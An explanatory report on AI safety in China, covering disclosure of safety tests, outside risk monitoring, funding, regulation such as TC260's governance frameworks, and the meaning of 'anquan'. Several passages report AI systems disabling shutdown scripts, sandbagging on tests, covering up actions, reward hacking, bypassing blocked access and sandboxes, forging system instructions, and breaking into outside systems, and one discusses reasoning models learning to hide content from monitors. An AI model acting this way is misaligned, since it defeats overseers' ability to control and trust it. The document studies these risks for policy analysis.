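| Leading developers (Concordia AI) | May 2024 to June 2025 | 3 of 13 (23%) | ZDNet Korea |
| Leading developers (Concordia AI) | One year, 2026 report | 5 of 10 (50%) | The Korea Times |
| Releases, results at any time (SemiAnalysis) | 2021 to 15 September 2026 | 31 of 857 (3.6%) | The Indian Express |
| Releases, results by launch (SemiAnalysis) | 2021 to 15 September 2026 | 9 of 857 (1.1%) | The Indian Express |

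Half of the companies can disclose results while less than 4% of the models have any because Concordia AI counts companies and SemiAnalysis counts individual models. If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes test results only for the largest, Concordia AI counts it as a company that discloses, while SemiAnalysis counts one release with results and nine without. Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis doesn't apply a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. SemiAnalysis also included 116 research models along with 741 meant for products, and it went back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when companies had less reason to publish such tests.

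Concordia AI's figure therefore better shows whether companies ever publish safety results, while SemiAnalysis's better shows whether someone who downloads a particular model will find any. The second question matters a lot for open-weight models, because a small or adapted version may lack the main model's safeguards. Timing also matters for these models because copies can't be recalled after launch, and 22 of the 31 releases with results got them only then.

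SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for the United States, so the 3.6% doesn't show how far Chinese companies are behind American ones. American companies also release many versions of their models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for only some of their major launches. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding is more informative than the 3.6% because it doesn't depend on counting small versions.

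Some companies outside China also have weak safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades leading AI companies on safety and fails three: DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies from several countries promised to manage the risks of their frontier models. By October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had done what they promised, but AI Frontiers describes compliance elsewhere as patchy too.

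SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, but warned that companies might have tested these models privately. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that Z.ai has said it uses a service from the internet company NetEase to check models for dangerous capabilities before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

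Chinese laboratories do reveal some embarrassing things in technical papers. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, read those published in 2026 and found that all the laboratories were struggling with reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score in a way its developers didn't intend. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing. DeepSeek was the most forthcoming. It reported that its model reached GitHub, a code-sharing website, by a side route after the company had blocked access, tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems. MiniMax described reward hacking in mathematical proofs but didn't discuss whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes.

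None of these papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident in another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. Such incidents may not have happened in China, or they may not have been disclosed. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. US federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, and Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the July break-in.

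### Tests by outsiders

Concordia AI runs its own tests for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform instead of relying on developers' results. It tests models from 15 developers for risks in four areas (cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control) and gives each model a Risk Index in each area. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models were among the most capable in the world in 2025 but scored low in all four areas, so good safeguards must lower the index.

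*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of the results for the third quarter of 2025, shows that the highest risk index recorded for any model rose in all four areas within a year: by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Because a record high cannot fall, these figures describe the riskiest models, not the typical one. Cyber risk in DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, for example, peaked early and then fell.

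Concordia AI reported worse results in 2026. In May it said that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. This makes sense, because developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but refusal doesn't help if the model does something dangerous that nobody requested. In July Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform at the Shanghai conference. In August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may use different tests or a different formula, so it isn't safe to compare the severalfold rise directly with the 2025 percentages.

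CAICT found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. In early 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on users' own devices. *AI Safety in China* reports that these agents rarely produced harmful text, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. The findings don't name companies, so they don't help a customer choose a product. CnAISDA is unlikely to provide company-by-company results soon. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it mainly represents China abroad and doesn't appear to have the structure for testing models itself.

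### Donors, the state and paying customers

In the West, private donors pay for much of the safety research that companies don't do. ChinaTalk estimates these donations at $250 million to $600 million a year. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and one or two of them could finance a whole field, but none has done so.

ChinaTalk traces this to how China regulates charity. The 2016 Charity Law requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and Article 4 places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wants private money for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but it doesn't want civil society to become an independent source of political ideas. Corruption scandals have also left many people reluctant to give. Another law from the same year restricts foreign nonprofits, so American donors can't easily provide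 the money instead.

Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023 and American charities $557 billion, or 27 times as much. Wealth explains only a small part of the difference, since American billionaires together own about four times as much as Chinese ones. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave 67% of the American total. A company is less likely than a rich enthusiast to support research that may look odd to its shareholders or to officials. About 10% of Chinese donations, or $2 billion, went to scientific research of all kinds. Chinese donors would have to spend about an eighth of that $2 billion on AI safety to match even the lower estimate for the field in the West.

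The largest Chinese institutions that work on AI safety, such as Shanghai AI Lab, BAAI and CAICT, are therefore run or supported by the government. None of them has safety as its main purpose. Shanghai AI Lab comes closest, with a dedicated safety programme and a safety platform released in 2026, but it also builds the InternLM models, and its safety staff compete with the model builders for resources. Important bodies such as TC260 have few positions. A young researcher in London or San Francisco can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that no government or company cares about yet. According to ChinaTalk, a Chinese graduate with the same interests can hope for an underfunded doctoral place or one of a handful of jobs.

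Some of the money comes from customers, and regulation creates most of the demand. Before a chatbot goes public, the company behind it must file with the CAC. According to ChinaTalk, the filing requires a safety report of more than 100 pages, at least 10,000 blocked terms in 31 categories of risk, and a model that gives acceptable answers to a long series of sensitive questions. Large companies can meet these requirements easily, but student startups have to meet them too. Vendors on Taobao, China's biggest shopping website, offer to prepare the paperwork. ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino posed as a student founder and received quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). A successful filing can also lead to local subsidies worth far more than the vendors charge.

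Better-established firms sell actual testing. RealAI offers simulated attacks on a model and monitoring after release, and publishes research papers, some on loss of control. BotSmart combines help with the filing with tests of "ideological alignment". Another startup, Fangcun AI, published a report on a DeepSeek model in October 2026, according to Khaleej Times. Nobody outside these firms knows how much business they do. BotSmart claims that the Chinese market for AI safety exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024, is growing by 22.3% a year and could reach 242 billion yuan by 2028. These figures are inconsistent, since growth at that rate would bring the market to about 199 billion, and Corvino doesn't believe the forecast either.

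### Is money the main obstacle?

ChinaTalk concludes that the main bottleneck for AI safety in China is "not ideological but material". This is plausible for independent research. The article's author met many talented people in Beijing who would have loved to work on AI safety full-time. That is only an anecdote, but Concordia AI's counts also support this conclusion. Universities and state laboratories can pay salaries, and their output of safety papers has grown quickly. If ideology were the main barrier, it should have held these institutions back, since they are closer to the Party than a small nonprofit would be. In September 2026, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance argued in a newspaper of the Central Party School that nobody should build AI more intelligent than humans until people can be sure of controlling it.

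A lack of donors doesn't explain the behaviour of companies, however, since Alibaba and Tencent can afford to test their models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the Shanghai conference which suggest that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own. The regulators were mainly concerned with content and information security, and loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities.

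Several people at the conference blamed American chip controls, saying that a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to cut corners on safety. This argument has some merit, since a long series of tests on an agent uses computing power that could go into the next model. But Chinese companies have an incentive to make it because they want the controls lifted, and a chip shortage doesn't prevent them from publishing the results of tests they have already run.

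Some companies have done more safety work than China's published rules require, so compliance alone doesn't explain their behaviour. SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and don't require developers to assess how a frontier model could be misused. Yet some companies have deliberately reduced their models' hacking abilities, according to Khaleej Times. In October 2026 Concordia AI also reported on curbs on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi and on a new safety department at ByteDance. These companies may have been worried about their reputation abroad, or officials may have privately asked them to act.

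Independent groups are poor largely because of political decisions about who may give money and for what, so ChinaTalk's contrast between money and ideology is also too simple. ChinaTalk itself expects that Beijing would be unlikely to allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risks. Politics can limit openness in companies as well. Colville reports that Z.ai took down a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and that the company now says on its website that future findings will appear in state databases.

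Donations could pay for more researchers, if the government allowed such donations, but they wouldn't give Alibaba or DeepSeek a reason to test for loss of control and publish the results. A regulator could give them one. The CAC's filing rules created a market for political tests within about three years, but weak results on weapons-related tests have so far drawn little official response. Corvino expects the CAC to respond to AI agents by making companies liable for what their agents do. A company that faced criminal charges over an agent's behaviour would get little help from a list of 10,000 blocked terms and would need testers who can find out how the agent really behaves.

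## Do Chinese and Western experts mean the same thing by AI safety?

Chinese officials use one word, *anquan*, for what English speakers would probably call content control, data security, reliability and safety, and would assign to different departments. A Chinese regulator who asks a company to prove that its chatbot is *anquan* may want to know whether it criticises the Communist Party, leaks users' phone numbers, crashes, or would resist a shutdown.

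### One phrase, two policies

The principles in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) open with a sentence that uses *anquan* five times. The drafters invoke China's foreign-policy doctrine of common *anquan*, promise to give development and *anquan* equal weight, mention AI's *anquan* risks, assign *anquan* responsibilities to companies, and call for AI that is *anquan*, reliable, fair and transparent. A translator would naturally write "security" for the first and "safe" for the last, but would have to guess at the three in between. On its own title page, TC260 translates *anquan* as "Safety" in the framework's name and as the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

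The promise about development is a stock phrase of Chinese policy, *fazhan he anquan bingzhong* (发展和安全并重). *Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", and the translator's choice changes how the same policy sounds in English. "Give equal weight to development and safety" sounds like advice to test new technology before people use it, and a Western laboratory might respond by offering to compare test methods. "Give equal weight to development and security" sounds like a warning about spies, hackers and unrest, and the same laboratory might wonder whether it is one of the threats.

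Chinese officials switch between "safety" and "security" in English as well. According to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked in September 2026 about the American debate on AI risk and said that Beijing puts equal emphasis on AI development and security. He also promised AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable" and cited the new AI Safety Governance Framework.

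Translators have handled this differently. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security" for a document that soon discusses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the worries of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which most English speakers would now call safety topics. Jeffrey Ding writes "safety/security" throughout *ChinAI #343*, his translation of a CAICT report, which is accurate but leaves the reader to work out which one the Chinese writer meant. It is usually more helpful to ask what could go wrong and who would be hurt than to focus on the word.

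English usage has also shifted. Britain opened an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, which many people took as a shift in priorities. The change was barely noticeable in Chinese, which uses *anquan* for both "safety" and "security".

### From version 1.0 to version 3.0

A government's list of AI safety risks is better evidence of what it means by "safety" than the word itself. TC260 has published three such lists, so readers can see what the drafters added as AI changed.

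TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024 to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's proposal for international cooperation on AI. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that it dealt with risks from flaws in the technology itself and from its use. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the Chinese framework includes the possibility that advanced AI could obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. This possibility already had a small place in version 1.0, which listed it among ethical risks for the future.

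Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. It added principles for trustworthy AI and what TC260 calls derivative risks, meaning effects on society at large such as lost jobs and ethical problems. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, notes that the committee also rewrote its safety guidelines to cover each stage of an AI system's life, from development to use.

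TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that two bodies linked to the CAC helped draft it, along with research institutes and companies. The new version has separate sections on AI agents and on embodied AI, such as robots. In the preface, the drafters write that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. They add that attention and vigilance are needed as to whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control.

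The list of model risks now includes behaviour that Western alignment researchers have studied for years. To complete a task, a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In TC260's examples, some models changed or disabled a shutdown script and carried on with their task. Some recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others, trying to raise their scores, used flaws in a test environment to break out and intrude into real systems.

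TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports rather than its own tests, and names no companies. The last one closely resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The problem isn't limited to American models. Researchers said that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters article in The Standard.

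A Chinese official and a Californian safety researcher could agree on these points. They would probably find it harder to agree on a risk TC260 lists two pages later, that "some countries" use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off the AI supply chain, including chips, software and tools. TC260 counts this as an inherent *anquan* risk of AI, in the same chapter as deceptive models. *Anquan* can mean either safety or security. A threat to supply is an ordinary security concern, like dependence on imported oil, but it seems absurd as a safety risk because export controls can't make a model deceive anyone.

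OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a South Korean commentary, compares the framework with the risks under discussion in the US Congress. The framework covers the catastrophic risks discussed in Congress and adds illegal content that threatens ideological security, cognitive warfare (the use of information to shape how an enemy's population thinks), the loss of cultural diversity, and limits on carbon emissions. An appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The commentary concludes that Americans fear technology that escapes human control, while China fears technology that escapes the order of state and society. This contrast is slightly overstated, because American officials also worry about foreign influence campaigns, and TC260 clearly worries about AI escaping human control. Still, the Chinese framework is broad enough that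 a Chinese delegation can discuss AI *anquan* for a whole day without leaving it or mentioning any risk the American side came to discuss.

### Guidance and binding law

Version 3.0 is still voluntary, though Wen calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow. Poe Zhao, founder of the research outlet Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that TC260 asks developers to validate safety during training but gives outside evaluators no enforceable right to observe. The binding duties are in other documents, most of which concern what a service shows to the public.

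| Document | Legal force | Main subject | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Binding since 2023 | AI services for the public, including their training data | The Indian Express |
| National standard on generative AI | In effect since November 2025; companies must meet it to file a model | 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" first | China Media Project |
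| Rules on AI companions | Binding since July 2026 | Emotional chatbots, with a ban on virtual partners for minors | Concordia AI |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Everything from hallucination to self-improvement | TC260 |
| Standard on agent safety | Will be mandatory; still in drafting | AI agents | The Standard |

The risks closest to Western fears of catastrophe are mostly in the voluntary documents. However, according to OhmyNews, the framework feeds into national standards, which feed into rules for each industry and then into the daily practice of companies. Companies may later be legally required to address a risk that TC260 lists this year.

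AI agents are furthest along this path. In April 2026 TC260 published a 90-page report on them that identified 11 threats and proposed eight new standards, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In May the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, told Reuters that the mandatory standard now being drafted would be the first of its kind in the world.

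Drafters can also drop a risk, as those working on the generative AI standard did with long-term risks when they wrote its first national version. Even a binding rule may have little effect. In the introduction to its translation of the final standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the Georgetown University research centre CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, because competition is fierce and companies release new models so quickly.

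Zhao points out a larger gap in the Interim Measures, which apply to companies that provide a service to the public in mainland China and may not clearly cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights. Regulators therefore have the most control over chatbots offered to the public in China, and less over open-weight models that people abroad download and modify, which is the case that worries foreigners most.

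### Why CAICT ranks loss of control below data leaks

Experts can agree that a risk exists and still disagree about how much to spend on it this year. CAICT gave an unusually explicit ranking of risks in a November 2025 report on AI safety. According to Concordia AI, the ranking rates each risk on the severity of the harm, its likelihood, and the maturity of the technology involved.

CAICT gives top priority to risks that are severe, likely and already posed by current systems. Data leaks from the chatbots that some industries use get medium priority, because they do less harm but happen often and involve mature technology. CAICT gives medium-to-low priority to self-awareness and loss of control in artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks). It rates the possible harm as very high, but considers the event unlikely in the near term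 and the technology immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

This is a defensible way to plan a ministry's budget. An official who has to choose between preventing a leak of hospital records this winter and preparing for a machine that doesn't exist yet will choose to protect the records. CAICT also took some frontier risks seriously. It tested 15 coding models and rated two as high risk and nine as medium. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

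CAICT treats low likelihood and technological immaturity as reasons to give a risk lower priority. Its use of immaturity is the weak point. Many Western safety researchers would say that the immaturity of AGI is a reason to start now, since finding a reliable way to control such a system could take years and has to be done before the system arrives. They would also say that very high severity can outweigh low likelihood. Both sides can understand the facts correctly and still reach different answers, so better translation wouldn't settle the disagreement.

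New evidence might change CAICT's assessment of loss of control, which it tied to a future AGI. Ten months later, TC260 listed models that refuse shutdown and break out of tests among the risks of present systems, citing cases that had already happened. If CAICT applied its method again, it would have to raise at least its estimate of how likely such incidents are. In September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems outside. CAICT fits Tse's summary that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised".

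CAICT observed that foreign companies' evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese companies' evaluations focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

### Is political control part of the Chinese concept?

Alex Colville thinks summaries like Tse's are too reassuring. His 2025 essay for the China Media Project starts with a pledge on AI safety that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The English version promised testing for "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that China cares about the same safety risks as his own side.

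Colville uses the national standard on generative AI to infer what the companies understood by the words they signed. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standard, which requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly. The first risks it lists are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. A set of sample questions, partly written by a body central to the drafting, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville concludes that the companies most likely understand AI safety as a Party-led project that puts political security first.

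He then asked three approved Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's (now Z.ai) models recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic minorities. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but promoted official ones. When asked about Taiwan's democratisation, Zhipu's model denied that it had happened, although the company regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety.

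Asking three chatbots one question can illustrate censorship but not measure it, though few people doubt that Chinese chatbots censor. It is more doubtful that the standard shows what companies mean by safety in the pledge. A company must pass the political tests to sell a chatbot in China, so passing them is little evidence of what its engineers think about a model that deceives its evaluators. The engineers may well use *anquan* to mean both political control and technical safety, as the word allows. CSET's notes on its translation of a 2024 version of the rules describe a similar mixture among more than 30 risks. Some, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal data, are familiar everywhere, while others are specific to the censored Chinese internet.

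Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Colville criticises, had argued that the vague official term was starting to include international concerns, especially about existential risk. Later events mostly support Sheehan. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. High-level official statements also became more specific. The Party's Third Plenum of 2024 had only called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, while a later official account, covered in *AI Safety in China #20*, mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges", early warning and emergency response. In June 2026 Xi Jinping warned of a "loss of control" of AI, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Zeng Yi, of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told CBS News in a paper that the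 danger of human extinction was growing by the day.

Political concerns have not faded. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risks on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0. Thorbecke notes in *AI armageddon looks different from China* that the essay doesn't mention human extinction. Chen's main concern was that deepfakes and influence operations could ruin social stability, followed by cyber threats. Colville is therefore right about the order of priorities for at least some of the most powerful people in the system, but his evidence doesn't show that the concern about catastrophe is fake.

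Thorbecke gives an example in which the two sides cooperated without needing to agree fully on what AI safety means. In September 2026 Calif, a small California security company, showed that it could use AI tools to build an attack that took over a WeChat account within seconds with just an incoming call. It told Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Tencent's engineers quickly fixed the flaws. Their cooperation didn't require Calif to approve of the Party's close watch over WeChat, which has more than a billion users, or Tencent to share Silicon Valley's fears.

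Some safety work, such as defending models against attacks on their safeguards, is harder to separate from politics. TC260 describes these attacks as attempts to make a model produce "illegal information". In China that can include both a recipe for a nerve agent and a frank account of Taiwanese democracy. A foreign laboratory that shares a method for making models harder to trick would help to suppress both, because the method works regardless of what content is forbidden.

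Political rules could make deceptive models harder to catch. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read these steps for signs that a model is planning to cheat. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, tested R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. According to *ChinAI #351*, they called this a "new type of content security risk". A developer under pressure to remove such material might train the model to write cleaner reasoning. The model could then learn to leave out whatever its overseers dislike, and researchers would have less reason to trust what they read. No one has shown that this has happened in China, but it is one way that improving one kind of *anquan* could damage another.

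Colville also notes that some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments using AI to manipulate public opinion. Anyone who accepts that can't treat Chinese censorship as a side issue. Joint statements in favour of "AI safety" in general would then do real harm, because Beijing could cite them to defend its political tests. A more specific joint statement, such as one saying that no model should be able to disable its own shutdown script, would not help Beijing justify censorship.

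### "Super intelligence" and superintelligence

On 22 September 2026, US President Donald Trump announced that his administration would call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in official communications, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington that week, Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new name.

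China neither confirmed nor denied this when reporters asked its foreign ministry on 26 September about the term, which appeared in the American account of the visit. The spokesperson said that China attaches importance to the American position and respects its choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that AI was still advancing and that the parties could seek consensus as it did. This answer avoided a quarrel with Trump, but China did not change its own terminology. Its account of the visit, as NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks* relays it, kept to "AI dialogue".

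Researchers were already using "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses the best human minds in almost every field when President Trump made "super intelligence" his new name for AI. When Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that he wasn't using Trump's term. In English, the space between the two words hints at the difference. Chinese is written without spaces, and its usual term for superintelligence, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), is also the most literal translation of Trump's phrase. A Chinese official could therefore read a proposal to ban superintelligence as a proposal to ban AI.

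The Chinese phrase *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) caused a similar puzzle that month. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in such an event AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The English version was "intelligence explosion", which in Western writing means a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". *Baofa* can describe a volcanic eruption, the outbreak of a war or a sudden boom.

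The choice of term matters less here, because a threat to human survival is alarming either way. Sheehan called the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article didn't call for a slowdown.

The post reports an impression that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. That would explain some of the distance between the two sides' experts. People who expect AI to become about as capable as a very good engineer will think of managing it like an employee, with rules, supervision and dismissal, while people who expect it to outthink all engineers together will doubt that supervision can work. This is only an impression, however, and some company leaders in China already talk openly about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu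 wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

### Liu Chong's proposal for shared terms

Liu Chong works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank with close ties to the Ministry of State Security. He has proposed that China and the United States agree on common terms for AI risks and common levels of response. Officials would need to know what the other side means when something goes wrong, but each country could keep its own concept of AI safety.

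Even "loss of control" doesn't have a shared meaning yet. Suppose an agent in a Shanghai laboratory ignores a stop command for ten minutes, until engineers cut its network connection. Under the Chinese policy of May 2026, this could count as operational loss of control, since the policy calls for developers to block such behaviour and recover from it. It would not count under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because people regained control. An American official who received a warning of "loss of control" from Beijing might therefore prepare for a far worse emergency than the one that occurred.

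Response levels could prevent this if each level were defined by facts both sides can observe, such as whether the agent reached outside systems, whether it copied itself, and whether anyone can still switch it off. But scales differ even within China. CAICT sorts models into four levels of risk, Shanghai AI Lab uses a yellow line and a red line, and version 3.0 of TC260's framework has five levels, according to OhmyNews. American companies' scales don't match one another either.

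An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, a forum that the CAC organises, has worked on part of the problem. In a November 2025 report led by Zeng Yi and the University of Cambridge's Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the committee called for shared evaluation tools, cross-border early warning, and emergency protocols that could include halting a model's deployment. Concordia AI noted that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, so this was still a project of experts rather than leaders.

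Zhao thinks the most practical subjects to begin with are incident notification, agents that nobody can control, and misuse by criminals and other non-state actors. Officials could define these without settling what a chatbot may say about Taiwan or whether American export controls are an AI risk. Chinese negotiators would have to accept a shared list much shorter than TC260's, and American negotiators would have to stop using "super intelligence" for both a chatbot and a machine that could outwit its makers.

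## What keeps Chinese and Western AI researchers apart?

Shared definitions help only people who meet or read each other's work, and Chinese and American AI researchers seem to work together less than they did a few years ago. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. She found that AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint publications has been declining.

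A falling share of joint papers doesn't prove that anyone ended a collaboration. If Chinese researchers write many more papers with one another, the share falls even when every old partnership continues. The pandemic also stopped most travel from 2020, but political relations worsened at about the same time. Translators and conferences could correct misunderstandings, but some conflicts would remain even if both sides understood each other perfectly, so it matters how much of the separation each kind of problem causes.

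### The argument from misunderstanding

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings undermine trust, relative to deep disagreements. It accepts that such disagreements exist, for example over the relationship between the individual and the state. Zeng Yi is one of the five authors, and the paper draws on a July 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese universities.

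The paper counts mistrust among the biggest barriers to cooperation on AI. It traces this mistrust to political rivalry and to a belief that Eastern and Western values cannot be reconciled. The paper disputes that belief, noting that people who hold it often offer no evidence, that "Eastern" covers Chinese, Japanese and Korean traditions that differ a lot from one another, and that Western values have changed greatly over time. If a supposed clash of values is often a mistake about facts, correcting the facts should remove some of the mistrust, even while the rivalry continues.

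Privacy is the paper's main example. China's police ministry banned 100 apps over data privacy in November 2019, yet many people in the West assume that China has little interest in protecting personal data. Chinese observers, in turn, tend to treat the United States as the whole of the West and overlook how differently Europe thinks about privacy. China's first general law on personal data, which took effect in November 2021, partly supports the paper's argument. But the law restrains companies far more than the police, so Western worries about state surveillance in China are not a misunderstanding.

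The paper makes a similar point about China's social credit system. Western media have presented it as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens. Scholars it cites describe a web of separate schemes, in which financial institutions give most of the scores and many measures target fraud and corruption in local government. The paper acknowledges real reasons for concern, but suggests people could discuss them more usefully if they knew how the system worked.

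A small translation problem affected how Americans read China's 2017 plan for AI. Chinese has no articles, so one phrase in the plan can mean that China will become either "a" or "the" primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some English translations used "the", and Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then said that the Chinese government had announced its intention to dominate the industry. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues prefer the softer reading, which participants in their workshop also gave them. But it softens the plan's ambition less than they suggest, because the same passage calls for Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level overall.

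Where values do differ, the authors think people can still support the same rule for different reasons, as Buddhists and Western liberals can both support human rights. Some philosophers object that a rule everyone can accept may be too vague to mean anything. The authors reply that a rule with several independent justifications is more robust than a rule with only one. This reply works best for narrow rules, such as a ban on models that disable their own shutdown scripts. A principle like "AI should respect privacy" is so broad that each side can interpret it however it likes.

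Powerful governments and companies can ignore what scholars agree on, but the paper cites cases in which experts had influence: arms-control specialists during the Cold War, the scientists behind the protection of the ozone layer, and the campaign against Google's work for the Pentagon. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and the company said it would not renew the contract. This example is weaker now, because in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. The paper acknowledges that it does not analyse political tensions and power in any depth.

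Proposals for bringing the researchers together include joint research programmes, good translations of important papers, conferences that alternate between continents, exchanges for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, and simpler visas. These proposals assume that more contact leads to better understanding and that governments will allow that contact.

Ammar Younas, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, criticises the paper on different grounds in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025). He lists it among works that treat culture as something to manage within an existing ethical scheme. He thinks shared values emerge through the exchange between cultures itself. He points to a collection of more than 100 sets of AI principles from governments, companies and research institutions around the world, in which fairness, transparency, privacy and safety recur. But he relies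 on his own reading of the collection's keywords, and publishing a principle takes a company little effort. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues had already warned that countries may rank the same principles differently when those principles conflict.

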